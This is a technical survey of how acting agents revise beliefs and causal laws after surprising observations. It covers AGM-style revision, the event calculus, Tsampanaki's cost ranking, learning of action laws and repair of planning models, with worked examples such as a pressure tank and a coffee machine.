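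Belief evolution assumes that the record of actions is infallible, that the agent knows all the actions' effects, that no action fails, and that nobody else intervenes. If an observation could not have followed the recorded actions from any initial state, the agent discards it. If several observations are possible individually but conflict with one another, the agent discards as few as it can and keeps the more reliable ones. "As few as it can" could mean the smallest number of observations, or a set from which the agent cannot restore any member without a contradiction. Hunter and Delgrande use the second definition but say that neither has a clear theoretical advantage.

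The tank agent's response to a rise in pressure depends on its causal laws. If they allow opening the relief valve to raise the pressure only when the inlet is open, the agent will conclude that the inlet was open from the start. If they allow no rise from any initial state, it will reject the reading, however often the pressure rises. A failed action or a refitted valve would therefore leave the agent with a false model it could not correct. Hunter and Delgrande acknowledge this limitation. Other methods also let the agent doubt its record of actions, by assigning penalties to changes in the initial facts and recorded events, or by ranking possible histories of actions.

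Update on its own fails differently, because it cannot correct beliefs about the past. In an example from Friedman and Halpern, a driver parks her car outside her house with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has a key and may have borrowed the car while she was inside. Under their model of update, she concludes that the fuel disappeared after she came out, because the model ranks histories higher the later their first abnormal event occurs. They concede that this result is partly an artefact of their representation, but consider it the most straightforward reading of Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory.

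They also prove that update keeps correct beliefs correct if each observation is enough to identify what has just changed. A database may meet this condition, since its users report each change as they make it, but an agent that sees only part of its surroundings often won't meet it.

### What an observation tells an agent that has acted

Both revision and update take a sentence as input and assume that observing it conveys nothing except that it is true. Friedman and Halpern use a basement light to show how strong this assumption is. An agent is rarely in her basement, but her children often leave the light on there, so even when the light is on, she is more likely to be outdoors than in the basement. But if she sees that the light is on, she must be in the basement.

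How surprising an observation is also depends on what the agent has just done. A loud noise would normally be surprising and need an explanation, but an agent that has just pulled the trigger of a gun should expect one, and hearing it confirms the agent's model. An agent therefore has to judge an observation by how plausible it was given the action, which it can't do if its revision method receives only the sentence "there was a loud noise".

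Friedman and Halpern propose that the agent rank entire histories, including its actions and observations, by plausibility and rule out those that conflict with what it has learned. The remaining histories keep their relative order. This extends conditioning, the operation behind Bayes' rule, from probability to plausibility in general. In their example of a faulty circuit, histories with fewer broken components are more plausible. If the test results fit a failure of component 1, a failure of component 3, or a joint failure of components 2 and 7, the agent believes that either 1 or 3 has failed. If a further test rules out both, the agent can fall back on the joint failure, which it had ranked lower but not ruled out.

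They show that revision and update are both forms of conditioning and differ in the initial ranking of histories. The dispute about which change is minimal then becomes a dispute about which histories were plausible to begin with. A designer can at least compare this ranking with evidence about how often inlets leak and valves get refitted, whereas a count of changed facts depends mostly on the vocabulary the designer chose.

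### Revising more than once

The AGM postulates constrain a single revision, but an agent that keeps acting will have to revise repeatedly. Friedman and Halpern show why its current beliefs are not enough to determine each revision. Suppose the tank agent believes that the inlet is shut and that the gauge works, and is more confident about the gauge. If it learns that one of these beliefs is false, it should give up the belief about the inlet. If an engineer had first confirmed that the inlet was shut, the agent might reasonably blame the gauge. But the confirmation adds no new belief, so an AGM operator that depends only on the set of beliefs must give the same result in both cases.

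Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, added four postulates to govern sequences of observations. In terms of the plausibility ranking, an agent that learns p must obey these conditions:

- It keeps the existing order among the worlds in which p is true.
- It keeps the existing order among the worlds in which p is false.
- If a world with p was more plausible than a world without p, it remains more plausible.
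- If a world with p was at least as plausible as a world without p, it remains at least as plausible.

Learning p can therefore make the worlds with p more plausible relative to the others, but never less. The engineer's report could make the worlds with a shut inlet plausible enough that a faulty gauge becomes the better explanation. As a result, an agent that learns p and then something that contradicts p ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only the second thing.

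An earlier version of these postulates, from 1994, was inconsistent with the AGM postulates. Darwiche and Pearl removed the conflict by applying revision to the agent's whole belief state, which can include its ranking of worlds, rather than only to the set of sentences it believes (Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, 2020). Their postulates don't specify how far the worlds where p is true should rise in the ranking. Logicians have proposed many answers and disagree about which are adequate.

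When no action changes the world between observations, belief evolution satisfies all four postulates. It also shows why an agent should keep observations that seemed redundant when it made them. Hunter and Delgrande consider an agent that believes a bird is red, then hears that it is black, and later that it is red or yellow. If the agent trusts recent reports more, it discards "black" and goes back to believing that the bird is red. Suppose that, between these two reports, it also heard that the bird was yellow or black. This added nothing at the time, because the agent already believed that the bird was black. Once it discards "black", the two remaining reports together imply that the bird is yellow.

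## Revising an event calculus theory after an unexpected observation

Belief evolution lets an agent correct its beliefs about the initial state, but not its record of actions. In a master's thesis, Tsampanaki develops a method that can revise both in theories written in the event calculus. An observer who finds the turkey alive after a recorded shot can conclude either that the gun was never loaded or that nobody fired it. The method compares such explanations by cost.

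### Predicting with the event calculus

*A logic-based calculus of events* (Kowalski and Sergot, 1986) introduced the event calculus for logic programs, especially in database applications. Engineers now also use it to check specifications of safety-critical systems. In *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026), Vašíček, Arias and colleagues favour it partly because its statements are close to the semi-formal language of engineering requirements. They cite an earlier analysis that found several inconsistencies and a safety violation in a real system's specification.

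Four predicates do most of the work:

- Happens(e, t): event e occurs at time t.
- Initiates(e, f, t): if event e occurs at time t, fluent f is true afterwards.
- Terminates(e, f, t): if event e occurs at time t, fluent f is false afterwards.
- HoldsAt(f, t): fluent f is true at time t.

Tsampanaki uses the discrete event calculus, in which times are whole numbers. A fluent is true at time t + 1 if an event at t initiates it, and false at t + 1 if an event at t terminates it. Otherwise the fluent keeps its value, a rule called the law of inertia.

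Her version of the shooting scenario has three causal laws. Loading the gun makes "loaded" true. Firing a loaded gun makes "loaded" false, and it also makes "alive" false. In symbols, the last of these laws is

HoldsAt(Loaded, t) → Terminates(Shoot, Alive, t).

At time 0 the turkey is alive and the gun is loaded, and the narrative contains one event, Happens(Shoot, 1). Nothing happens at time 0, so by inertia the turkey is still alive and the gun still loaded at time 1. The shot makes both fluents false at time 2, and inertia keeps them false at time 3.

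This derivation also relies on the default assumption that nothing unrecorded happened. Shanahan builds this default into the logic with circumscription, a technique that makes chosen predicates true of as few things as possible. In simple cases, this means that an event happened if and only if the narrative contains it, and that it has an effect if and only if some causal law gives it that effect.

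He applies the technique separately to the narrative and to the causal laws. Some earlier logics minimised change as a whole. They could not rule out a story in which the gun mysteriously became unloaded and the victim survived, because that story need not contain more changes than one in which the gun stays loaded and the victim dies.

Because of the default, a new fact can remove an old conclusion. If the observer learns that somebody unloaded the gun at time 0, the turkey's death no longer follows. Most research on belief revision assumes logics in which this cannot happen, so Tsampanaki borrows the ideas of the AGM model but cannot directly apply its theorems.

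The event calculus can also represent chance. In a variant that Shanahan discusses, somebody spins the gun's chamber before shooting. This releases "loaded" from inertia, so the theory implies neither that the turkey dies nor that it lives. Tsampanaki considers only deterministic domains.

### What a revision may change

In Tsampanaki's method, the agent's knowledge base has five parts:

- the general axioms of the event calculus
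- the causal laws of the domain
- the initial facts, which hold or fail to hold at time 0
- the narrative
- axioms stating that different names refer to different things.

An observation at time T reports that certain fluents are true or false at T. If the knowledge base already implies the observation, nothing changes. Otherwise the agent looks for revision candidates, which are altered knowledge bases that meet four conditions:

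- Only the initial facts and the narrative may differ from the original.
- The agent may not add or remove events later than T.
- The new knowledge base must be consistent.
- It must imply the observation.

The last condition matches the AGM success postulate, so no candidate can explain the observation as a misread gauge. Tsampanaki leaves minimal change out of the conditions because she considers it subjective and dependent on the domain. She handles it with a separate ranking that a designer can adjust. The agent adopts the best-ranked candidate. If several tie, it believes that one of them is true without settling on which, and if there are no candidates, it keeps its knowledge base unchanged.

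The method also covers agents that do not know all the initial facts. Such an agent considers several possible worlds, one for each way of filling in the unknown facts, and believes whatever is true in all of them. The actual world may not be one of them, so the agent can hold false beliefs.

### Five levels of cost

The ranking compares each candidate with the original knowledge base on five levels.

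| Level | What it counts | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events added to or removed from the narrative | The record of events is rarely wrong |
| 2 | Facts that go from known to unknown | A revision should lose little information |
| 3 | Ordinary facts that switch between true and false | The agent has better grounds for them than for defaults |
| 4 | Default facts that switch between true and false | The designer assumed them and nobody observed them |
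| 5 | Facts that go from unknown to known | Learning is welcome, but fewer changes are still better |

A default fact is one the designer fills in because it normally holds, such as "the patient takes the medicine". It loses its default status once an event changes it.

The candidate with the lowest cost on level 1 wins, however badly it does on the other levels. If there is a tie, level 2 decides, and so on down. Within each level, a change to the agent's beliefs about time T′ has the weight

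T − T′ + 1,

where T is the time of the observation. A change at the time of the observation therefore costs 1, and each step further back adds 1. Tsampanaki's intuition is that older knowledge should be more expensive to change.

Suppose the observer sees the turkey alive at time 3. If she removes the shot from the narrative, she changes an event at time 1, which scores 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 on level 1. If she instead assumes that the gun was unloaded at time 0, she changes no events and the score is 0. She prefers the revision with the lower score, so she concludes that the gun was unloaded.

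The thesis ends the comparison here because level 1 has already decided it. The same weights give the opposite preference on level 3. Assuming the gun was unloaded changes "loaded" at times 0 and 1 and "alive" at times 2 and 3, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10. Without the shot, the gun would still be loaded at times 2 and 3, so the observer changes both fluents at those times, for a total of 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6. The conclusion therefore depends on ranking events above facts.

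*Steps Towards Commonsense-Driven Belief Revision in the Event Calculus*, by Tsampanaki, Flouris and Patkos, describes an earlier version of the method that adds the weights of all changes into one sum. Each changed event has a weight of 2 and each changed fact a weight of 1, whatever its date. Removing the shot then gives a total of 6 and unloading the gun gives 4, so the observer still concludes that the gun was unloaded. But this conclusion depends on the weights. If older changes weigh more, as in the thesis, and events have the same basic weight as facts, removing the shot gives 9 and unloading the gun gives 10, so the observer concludes that nobody fired.

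In another variant, the observer doesn't know at first whether the gun is loaded, so she doesn't know whether the turkey survived. When she sees it alive, the best revision is again to conclude that the gun was unloaded. This revision incurs no penalty on the first four levels because it only turns unknown facts into known ones.

### Reordering the levels

Tsampanaki's second example shows how much the revision depends on the order of the levels. A medical assistant agent treats a patient who has either disease 1 or disease 2. Each disease has its own cure, which works only if the patient is reliable and takes it. The agent assumes by default that he is reliable.

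The agent proposes cure 1 at time 0, and at time 2 the patient is still ill. The agent concludes that he has disease 2, an explanation with no penalty on level 1. The thesis compares this with an explanation in which the patient is unreliable and the agent never proposed the cure, which has a penalty of 3. An explanation in which the patient heard the proposal and ignored it would also have no penalty on level 1. It ranks worse on a lower level because it overturns a default, whereas concluding that the patient has disease 2 only settles an open question.

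In a second round, the agent starts from this conclusion and proposes cure 2, but one step later the patient is still ill. Removing the proposal from the narrative would incur a penalty of 2 on level 1, so the agent keeps it and concludes that the patient isn't taking his medicine.

Tsampanaki then supposes that the agent is a prototype and prone to system failures. She swaps the top and bottom levels of the ranking, so that changes to events matter least. From the same observation, the agent now concludes that it never proposed cure 2. Both explanations have the same consequences for the patient's illness, but only the explanation that he is unreliable overturns a default. Because events now rank lowest, the agent prefers the explanation that leaves the default intact.

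An agent that concludes it failed to propose the cure should try again, while one that concludes the patient ignored the proposal should find out why. The designer chooses between these conclusions by judging how often the agent malfunctions, but a strict ranking expresses that judgement crudely. Under the original ranking, one missing event outweighs any number of changed facts, even if the agent is known to malfunction once a week.

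Other researchers have the opposite preference and explain a discrepancy by an unrecorded event. In *Diagnostic reasoning with A-Prolog*, an agent controls a physical device and normally observes everything that happens to it. When the device behaves unexpectedly, the agent may have to conclude that it missed an outside action, such as one that broke a component. The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) calls this a core principle of the approach. The robot in *Narrative based Postdictive Reasoning for Cognitive Robotics* (2013) also considers unseen outside actions, but only if none of its own actions could have caused the change.

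For the tank, these methods would explain the observation by assuming that somebody opened the inlet unseen, while Tsampanaki's ranking places higher the explanation that the inlet was open from the start. Which explanation is better depends on how often each happens, and the costs reflect those frequencies only if the designer sets them to do so.

### Searching the candidates

Tsampanaki implements the method in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which the programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds the solutions, called answer sets. A translation in *Reformulating the Situation Calculus and the Event Calculus* (2014) had made it possible to run event calculus theories on such solvers. When an observation arrives, her system takes these steps:

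1. A Java program works out which fluents and events could affect the observed fluent and sets the rest aside.
2. The solver, clingo, projects the initial facts through the narrative. It produces one answer set for each possible world.
3. A second Java program converts the answer sets into beliefs, marking each fluent at each time as believed true, believed false or unknown. If the observation conflicts with none of these beliefs, the system accepts it and waits for the next one.
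4. If there is a conflict, the solver considers every combination of initial facts and every combination of events at each time, and discards those that are inconsistent or don't imply the observation.
5. Penalty rules compare each remaining candidate with the original beliefs. The solver then minimises the five costs in order of priority, which it reads from a file that the designer can edit.

The fourth step is expensive. With F fluents, all of them initially unknown, there are 2^F possible worlds. For E kinds of event and an observation at time T, the thesis gives a worst-case complexity of

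O(2^(2F+E) × (T − 1)).

This count appears too low, because it adds up the combinations of events at each time, whereas a complete narrative combines choices made at different times. With E kinds of event and an observation at time T, there are 2^(E × (T − 1)) possible narratives. For four kinds of event and an observation at time 11, that is 2^40, or more than a trillion. A solver can rule out many of them without examining each one, and setting irrelevant fluents aside reduces the number further, but the growth is still exponential in the worst case.

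Quantities make the problem worse because clingo replaces every variable with each of its possible values before it starts solving. A gauge with 1,000 possible readings becomes 1,000 separate fluents at every time. Vašíček and colleagues avoid this by handling numbers and clock times as linear constraints and reasoning only about the moments when events occur. In their tests, the size of the number and time ranges did not affect performance. They use this approach to analyze systems. A revision method would still have to search the possible narratives.

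Tsampanaki demonstrates her program on the turkey and medical assistant examples. The thesis mentions an experimental evaluation only as possible future work, so it provides no evidence about how long the search takes on a realistic problem or how often the top-ranked explanation is the true one.

### When a causal law is wrong

A simple explanation for a live turkey is that the shooter missed. Tsampanaki's observer cannot reach this conclusion because one of her causal laws is that a shot from a loaded gun kills, and revision cannot alter causal laws. Tsampanaki rules out changing the laws for a practical reason: it would raise the problem of learning a domain from observations, which is outside the scope of her thesis. Other methods let the laws change. In *Axiom Learning and Belief Tracing for Transparent Decision Making in Robotics* (2020), a robot looks for missing laws after an inconsistency.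 *Online Learning Probabilistic Event Calculus Theories in Answer Set Programming* (2021) concerns learning event calculus rules from data, and Klassen and colleagues let observations change beliefs about the effects of actions.

With fixed laws, an agent has to explain a dynamics shift by something in the past. Suppose the tank agent's designer gave it these laws, which were correct at the time:

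- Opening the relief valve ends the overpressure if the inlet is shut.
- Shutting the inlet ends the overpressure if the relief valve is open.
- Opening or shutting the inlet or the relief valve changes its own position.

At time 0 the pressure is above the safe limit, and the agent believes that the inlet and the relief valve are both shut. It opens the relief valve at time 1 and expects the overpressure to be gone from time 2. But somebody has refitted the valve so that it feeds the tank, and at time 3 the pressure is still above the limit. The agent can't consider a refit, because that would mean changing the first law. Its cheapest explanations are these:

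| Explanation | Cost on level 1 |
|---|---|
| The inlet was open at time 0 | 0 |
| The agent never opened the relief valve | 3 |
| Somebody opened the inlet at time 0 | 4 |

It concludes that the inlet was open all along. It therefore leaves the relief valve open, which feeds the tank, and at time 4 sends a command to shut an inlet that is already shut. By its second law, the overpressure should end at time 5, but it does not. No change to the initial facts can explain this, so the agent has to alter the narrative:

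| Explanation | Cost on level 1 |
|---|---|
| The agent never shut the inlet | 2 |
| Somebody closed the relief valve at time 3 | 3 |
| The agent never opened the relief valve | 5 |

The agent now concludes that it never shut the inlet, so it tries again. When that fails too, the explanation with the lowest penalty is that it did not shut the inlet this time either. The weights penalize recent changes only lightly, so denying the latest action always carries a low penalty. The agent could repeat this indefinitely while the refitted valve keeps feeding the tank.

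Inspecting the inlet might not help, because the formal definition of the knowledge base includes initial facts and events but not past observations, so a later revision can contradict an earlier reading. Suppose that, after the first surprise, the agent looks at the inlet and finds it shut. The minimal revision is to assume that the inlet was shut from the start. This restores the agent's original beliefs, including the belief that opening the relief valve ended the overpressure. Tsampanaki says that handling a sequence of observations would require iterated revision, which she leaves for future work.

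The agent will usually find some explanation for an observation even if its causal laws are wrong, so its ability to explain every outcome is not evidence that the laws are right. If the theory has no automatic events and no constraints on which facts can hold together, the agent can explain any consistent observation by supposing that the observed facts already held at time 0 and that nothing has happened since.

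Automatic events can leave the agent with no candidates. Suppose the theory also includes laws under which a safety vent opens by itself whenever the pressure exceeds the limit, the open vent always ends the overpressure by the next time step, and no event can cause overpressure. Under these laws, the pressure can exceed the limit only at time 0. If the vent has since stopped working and the gauge shows overpressure at time 3, no set of initial facts and events can explain the reading. The method then leaves the knowledge base unrevised, and the agent continues to believe that the pressure is safe. If the gauge is accurate, the reading proves that one of the causal laws is false, but the agent disregards the reading because the laws cannot explain it.

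## Revising the laws that say what actions do

An agent that can change its causal laws could accept the gauge's reading and conclude that the safety vent no longer works as the law predicts. The agent would then have to decide how much of the law to give up. The vent may have stuck once, it may be broken for good, or every vent of its type may fail in cold weather. The reading fits all three conclusions, but they lead to different predictions about the next vent the agent relies on.

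### Giving up a law about a coffee machine

Varzinczak (2010), in *On Action Theory Change*, describes an agent that buys drinks from a coffee machine and holds three kinds of law:

- A static law relates facts within every state: coffee is always hot.
- An effect law gives the result of an action: if the agent has no coffee and buys one, she then has coffee.
- An executability law gives a condition under which an action is possible: with a token, she can buy.

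Experience can contradict each of these laws. The agent may get a cold coffee. The machine may run out of cups, so the coffee drains through the shelf and she gets no hot drink. During a blackout, she may be unable to buy anything even with a token.

Varzinczak's main operation is contraction, in which the agent stops believing a law without adopting its opposite. The agent's beliefs correspond to a set of maps, each showing the possible states, with arrows from state to state for each action. To contract a law, the agent keeps the existing maps and adds one in which the law fails. The new map must differ as little as possible from an existing one, and what has to differ depends on the kind of law.

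| Law to give up | Smallest alteration to the map |
|---|---|
| Executability law | Remove every arrow for the action from one state that meets the law's condition |
| Effect law | Add one arrow from such a state to a state without the effect |
| Static law | Add one state that violates the law, with no arrows to or from it |

After the blackout, the agent contracts the law that a token lets her buy. Her map has three states in which she holds a token: one with a hot coffee, one with some other hot drink and one with no drink. Removing the arrows from each state in turn gives three candidate theories, and a human engineer chooses between them. If the agent's hands were empty when the purchase failed, the natural choice is the theory that removes the arrows from the no-drink state. Under that theory, a token guarantees a purchase only if she already has a hot drink. This is an absurd account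 of a blackout, but the agent has no fluent for electric power, so the exception has to depend on something she can represent.

It is hard to remove one effect of an action without removing others. In the original map, buying always uses up the token. If the new arrow led to a state where the agent had no hot drink but still had her token, she would lose that law too. Varzinczak therefore allows the new arrow to lead only to states where every difference is required by the missing effect or by some other law.

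Giving up a static law requires more caution. Once the agent accepts that coffee can be cold, she has a new possible state but no information about what buying would do in it. Varzinczak leaves the new state without arrows. This preserves all the effect laws, but the agent no longer believes that a token always lets her buy. He proves that no contraction of static laws can always preserve both effect laws and executability laws, because an executability law may require an arrow out of the new state when every possible arrow would break an effect law.

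Varzinczak measures size by comparing sets of changes, as some update operators do, rather than by counting arrows. If the agent counted arrows, she would always place the exception in the state where the action has the fewest possible outcomes, even though having few outcomes is no reason to expect the action to fail there.

For an executability law, this measure leaves one candidate for every permitted state that meets the law's condition. With 20 more independent facts in the vocabulary, the three candidates for the coffee machine would become more than three million. An engineer can't inspect that many, so the agent needs some other way to decide how far an exception extends.

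### How many failures justify a general conclusion

Klassen and colleagues let the designer decide in advance which explanations the agent should prefer, by giving each type of exception a weight. In their example, the agent fails to pick up a cup twice and then fails to pick up a dish. A one-off exception has weight 2, an exceptional object has weight 3, and the rule that slippery things cannot be picked up has weight 4. The agent believes whatever is true in the situations with the lowest total weight.

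| Failures so far | One-off exceptions only | Exceptional objects only | Slippery things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup once | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cup twice | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Cup twice, dish once | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The agent can also mix types of explanation. After all three failures, an exceptional cup and a one-off failure with the dish would have a total weight of 5. The general rule has a weight of 4, so the agent adopts it. Assuming that both objects are slippery adds no weight, because the designer treated slipperiness as an ordinary property.

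The weights determine how many failures the agent needs before it generalises. If a one-off exception has weight a and an exceptional object has weight b, the agent blames the object once the number of failures exceeds b ÷ a. This happens at the second failure if a = 2 and b = 3, and at the eleventh if a = 1 and b = 10.

A designer could replace "slippery" with "is a cup", and the agent would then conclude from repeated failures with different cups that it cannot pick up any cup. But an agent restricted to the designer's generalisations can adopt a false one. This happens in the example from Klassen and colleagues, where the agent actually cannot pick up anything. The rule about slippery objects fits all three failures, so the agent will keep it until it tries to pick up something it believes is not slippery.

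This system can correct a law that was always wrong, but it has no general way to represent a dynamics shift, in which a law stops being true. The reason is that whether an object is exceptional never changes. Suppose the tank agent has opened its relief valve successfully a hundred times before somebody refits it. The agent cannot conclude that the valve is exceptional, because an exceptional valve would have failed from the start. It can only add a one-off exception for each new failure, unless the designer has also included a property of the valve that can change.

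### Learning an unknown event

An agent can also build a new law from the situations in which it was surprised. *Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) describes an agent called FoolMeTwice that does this for events outside its control. The agent first tries to explain its observations by events it knows and facts it could not observe. Each such assumption carries a penalty of 1. As a last resort, it can assume that an unknown event changed a fact between two observations, which carries a penalty of 10. The agent adopts the explanation with the lowest total penalty.

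If that explanation includes an unknown event, the agent tries to work out what triggers it:

1. For each surprise, it collects the states in which the event could have occurred.
2. It treats all the other states it believes it has passed through as states that did not trigger the event.
3. It searches for conditions that hold in none of those other states and that, between them, cover at least one state from every surprise.
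4. It adds a law under which the event occurs whenever one of these conditions holds.

Molineaux and Aha illustrate the result with *The Princess Bride*, in which Buttercup sinks into a kind of quicksand. The agent learns that she starts to sink whenever she is in a sandy place. The new law applies to every sandy place but only to Buttercup, because its effect is the specific fact that surprised the agent. The agent would be surprised again if its companion Westley stepped on the sand.

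They tested the agent in two simulated domains, with one event missing from the agent's model of each. In one, a satellite's lens breaks if it photographs an object that is too bright. In the other, a robot moves at half speed in mud that it cannot see, although it receives a signal when next to a muddy square. The agent's plans were significantly faster after one training scenario, and after five they saved more than 90 per cent of the time that a complete model would have saved.

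These conditions were favourable because the missing events were deterministic and did not depend on numerical quantities. The agent also assumes that its model is incomplete whenever its search finds no explanation, though the search may have stopped too early. If a prediction based on a learned law later proves false, the agent can abandon the law, with a penalty of 5, and learn a replacement from the enlarged set of examples.

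This agent would also have trouble with a refitted valve. It keeps the states from earlier scenarios, and a law's condition must be false in every state where the law's effect did not occur. If opening the valve used to lower the pressure and now raises it, the old states are counterexamples to the new law. The search for a condition can succeed only if some recorded fact distinguishes the states before the refit from those after it.

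### Waiting for enough evidence

FoolMeTwice may build a law from a single surprise, which is risky when observations contain errors. *Online Learning of Event Definitions* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2016) presents OLED, a system that changes a rule only when it has enough evidence. OLED learns event calculus rules about what initiates or terminates a fluent. For example, the fluent "these two people are moving together" might become true when both are walking close to each other in roughly the same direction.

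OLED starts with a rule that has no conditions and makes it more specific by adding them. For a rule that initiates a fluent, the score is the proportion of its predictions that were correct. For one that terminates a fluent, it is the proportion of cases in which the fluent should have continued and the rule correctly left it alone. The system keeps a running score for the current rule and for every candidate with added conditions. It adopts the best candidate when that candidate's lead over the second best exceeds

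ε = √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n),

where n is the number of examples so far and δ is the accepted probability of choosing wrongly. This is the Hoeffding bound, a limit on how far an average from n independent observations is likely to be from the true average. Katzouris and colleagues set δ to 1 in 100,000. At that setting, a lead of 0.1 justifies a change after 576 examples, while a lead of 0.01 needs more than 57,000. To avoid waiting so long over candidates that are nearly equal, OLED accepts the leader once ε has fallen below its own average so far.

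OLED processes each example once and then discards it. The researchers tested it on annotated videos of people in a public space. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the proportion of detections that were correct with the proportion of real cases detected, and equals 1 for a perfect result. For "moving together", OLED scored 0.812, compared with 0.751 for rules hand-written by experts. XHAIL, a learner that optimises its rules over the whole training set, scored slightly higher at 0.841 but took 7,836 seconds to train, compared with 12 for OLED. The comparison somewhat favours OLED because the researchers report the best of several parameter settings.

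The bound also assumes that the examples are independent. Katzouris and colleagues treat each pair of consecutive time points as a separate example, but neighbouring frames of the same walk are very similar. The true risk of a premature change is therefore probably higher than δ.

Averages over a whole history also respond slowly to a dynamics shift. OLED deletes a rule when its score falls below a threshold by more than ε. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, as it was for "moving together", and a rule has made 10,000 correct predictions and no wrong ones. If the world then changes so that the rule is always wrong, OLED will delete it only after about 10,700 errors. A long record of correct predictions keeps a good rule from being deleted because of noise, but it also delays the deletion of an obsolete rule. A learner that averages this way therefore needs a separate way to detect change, such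 as the changepoint methods that discard old experience.

### The smallest repair is often the wrong one

Researchers in automated planning face a similar problem when a hand-written model of actions contains mistakes. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) describes a survey by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati that distinguishes repairing a flawed model from learning one from scratch, and classifies repair methods by the constraints that the repaired model must satisfy. A common constraint is a list of test plans, some that must work and others that must fail. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher) points out that a finite list cannot express a property shared by infinitely many plans, and states the constraints in temporal logic instead.

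*LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) tests minimal change directly. It compares language models with an existing algorithm at repairing 12 planning models that other researchers had corrupted by randomly adding or removing preconditions and effects. The algorithm finds the smallest set of corrections under which every test plan behaves as it should.

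| Method | Agreement with the true corrections (F1) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest repair | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without the test plans | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the test plans | 0.82 | 92% |

The smallest repair passed every test by design, but it contained on average only 41 per cent of the true corrections. The true repair may be larger than the minimum, and when several repairs are equally small, the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. It also ignores the names of actions and facts. Language models can use these names to guess what the designer meant, for example that an action called "unload" should leave a truck emptier. Their guesses were closer to the truth but less reliable, and in one domain both language models in the table passed only 6 per cent of the tests. The benchmark is public, so the correct versions may also have been in their training data. Karimi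 Bavandpour and Bercher recommend combining the approaches, with a language model ranking the plausible repairs and a symbolic program ensuring that the chosen one passes every test.

An agent can act before settling on one repair. Hwang and Won simulated 24 devices, each with two stages that accept some settings and reject others. The agent started with a wrong rule for each stage and six observations, and GPT-6 Astra proposed a repair that fitted them. Only 16 of the 48 proposals were correct. One version of the agent relied on the proposal alone. Another gave the proposal half its confidence and spread the rest over all the repairs that fitted the observations. The second version's costs were 2.14 per cent lower, though they were lower on 8 devices, the same on 7 and higher on 9.

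When the agent did a series of jobs and learned from each, equal confidence in all the fitting repairs worked better still, with a total cost of 7,959.5 against 8,500.25 for favouring the proposal. Favouring one repair too early can keep an agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. The agent that favoured the proposal judged jobs not worth attempting more often and used a guaranteed backup instead, so it made fewer observations. It found evidence against 16 of the 32 wrong proposals, while the agent with equal confidence found evidence against 30.

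### Changing few mechanisms at once

In structural models, minimal change takes the form of altering as few equations as possible. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Causal Representation Learning*, give a reason to expect that this will often be right. A causal graph breaks a joint probability distribution into one factor for each variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its causes) × … × P(xₙ | its causes).

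Each factor in a causal model describes one mechanism, such as how the pressure depends on the valve. According to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few of these factors. An agent whose predictions start to fail should therefore look for one or two altered mechanisms and keep the rest of its model.

The argument for the hypothesis is that mechanisms in the physical world are largely separate. For example, a technician can refit a valve without affecting the gauge. This is a reason to expect sparse changes, but it does not show how often they occur in any particular environment.

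The hypothesis applies only if the arrows in the graph point the right way. Suppose a valve is open half the time, and the pressure is high 10 per cent of the time when the valve is open and 60 per cent when it is shut. Operators then start leaving the valve open 80 per cent of the time. In the correct graph, where the valve affects the pressure, only the valve's own factor changes. An agent with the arrow reversed would need two new factors, because the probability of high pressure falls from 35 to 20 per cent and the probability that the valve is open when the pressure is high rises from 14 to 40 per cent. If the hypothesis holds, the graph that needs fewer changes is more likely to be correct, which helps an agent that doesn't know the arrow's direction to infer it.

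The number of changes also depends on which variables the agent represents. If a plant switches to a thicker liquid, every pump and valve behaves differently. A model with a variable for the liquid's thickness can explain this with one change, but a model without it needs a new equation for almost every component. It is also a poor assumption that only a few laws have changed after a general refit or a software update that replaces several controllers together. An agent that revises only one law then will keep others that are no longer true.

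People appear to revise causal models in small steps. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2017) propose that a learner holds a single causal graph and revises it one link at a time. They found support for this account in three experiments in which people intervened on small causal systems to work out their structure.

One reason to revise a causal graph one link at a time is that the number of possible graphs soon becomes too large to keep track of. There are 25 graphs without cycles for three variables, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. But a learner who changes only one link at a time can get stuck. If two links are wrong and correcting either alone makes the predictions worse, the learner has no reason to make the first correction.

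## Choosing the most plausible explanation

An agent can avoid getting stuck in this way by comparing complete explanations instead of single corrections. Each explanation may change several beliefs, and the agent accepts the one that is most plausible overall, however many changes it involves. To do this, the agent needs one scale for the plausibility of facts, events and effects. Probabilities are one such scale, but many logicians use a coarser one that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in the 1980s.

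### Ranking functions

A ranking function κ assigns each possible world a whole number, its rank, that measures how strongly the agent disbelieves that world. At least one world has rank 0, and all worlds with that rank fit the agent's beliefs, while the others do not. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any world in which it is true. An agent believes a statement if its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief.

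The rankings behind AGM revision only put worlds in order, but an agent can also add ranks. Ranks can be read as orders of magnitude of probability. If each step up the scale means "ten times less probable", adding ranks corresponds to multiplying probabilities.

Spohn also gave a rule for learning, which Delgrande and Levesque summarise in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*. When an agent learns A, it shifts the ranks so that A has rank 0 and "not A" has some chosen rank d. The number d represents how firmly the agent accepts the new information, which Darwiche and Pearl's postulates do not specify.

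### An initial condition, an event and an outcome

*Generalized Update* (Boutilier, 1995) uses ranks to combine revision with update. In one example, a warehouse agent believes a forecast of snow on Route 1 and expects its trucks to be late. A truck then arrives on time, either because it got through the snow quickly or because there was no snow. If the second explanation is more plausible, the agent should stop believing that it snowed and expect the other trucks on time too. Update alone can't make this correction naturally, because it doesn't let the agent change its beliefs about the past.

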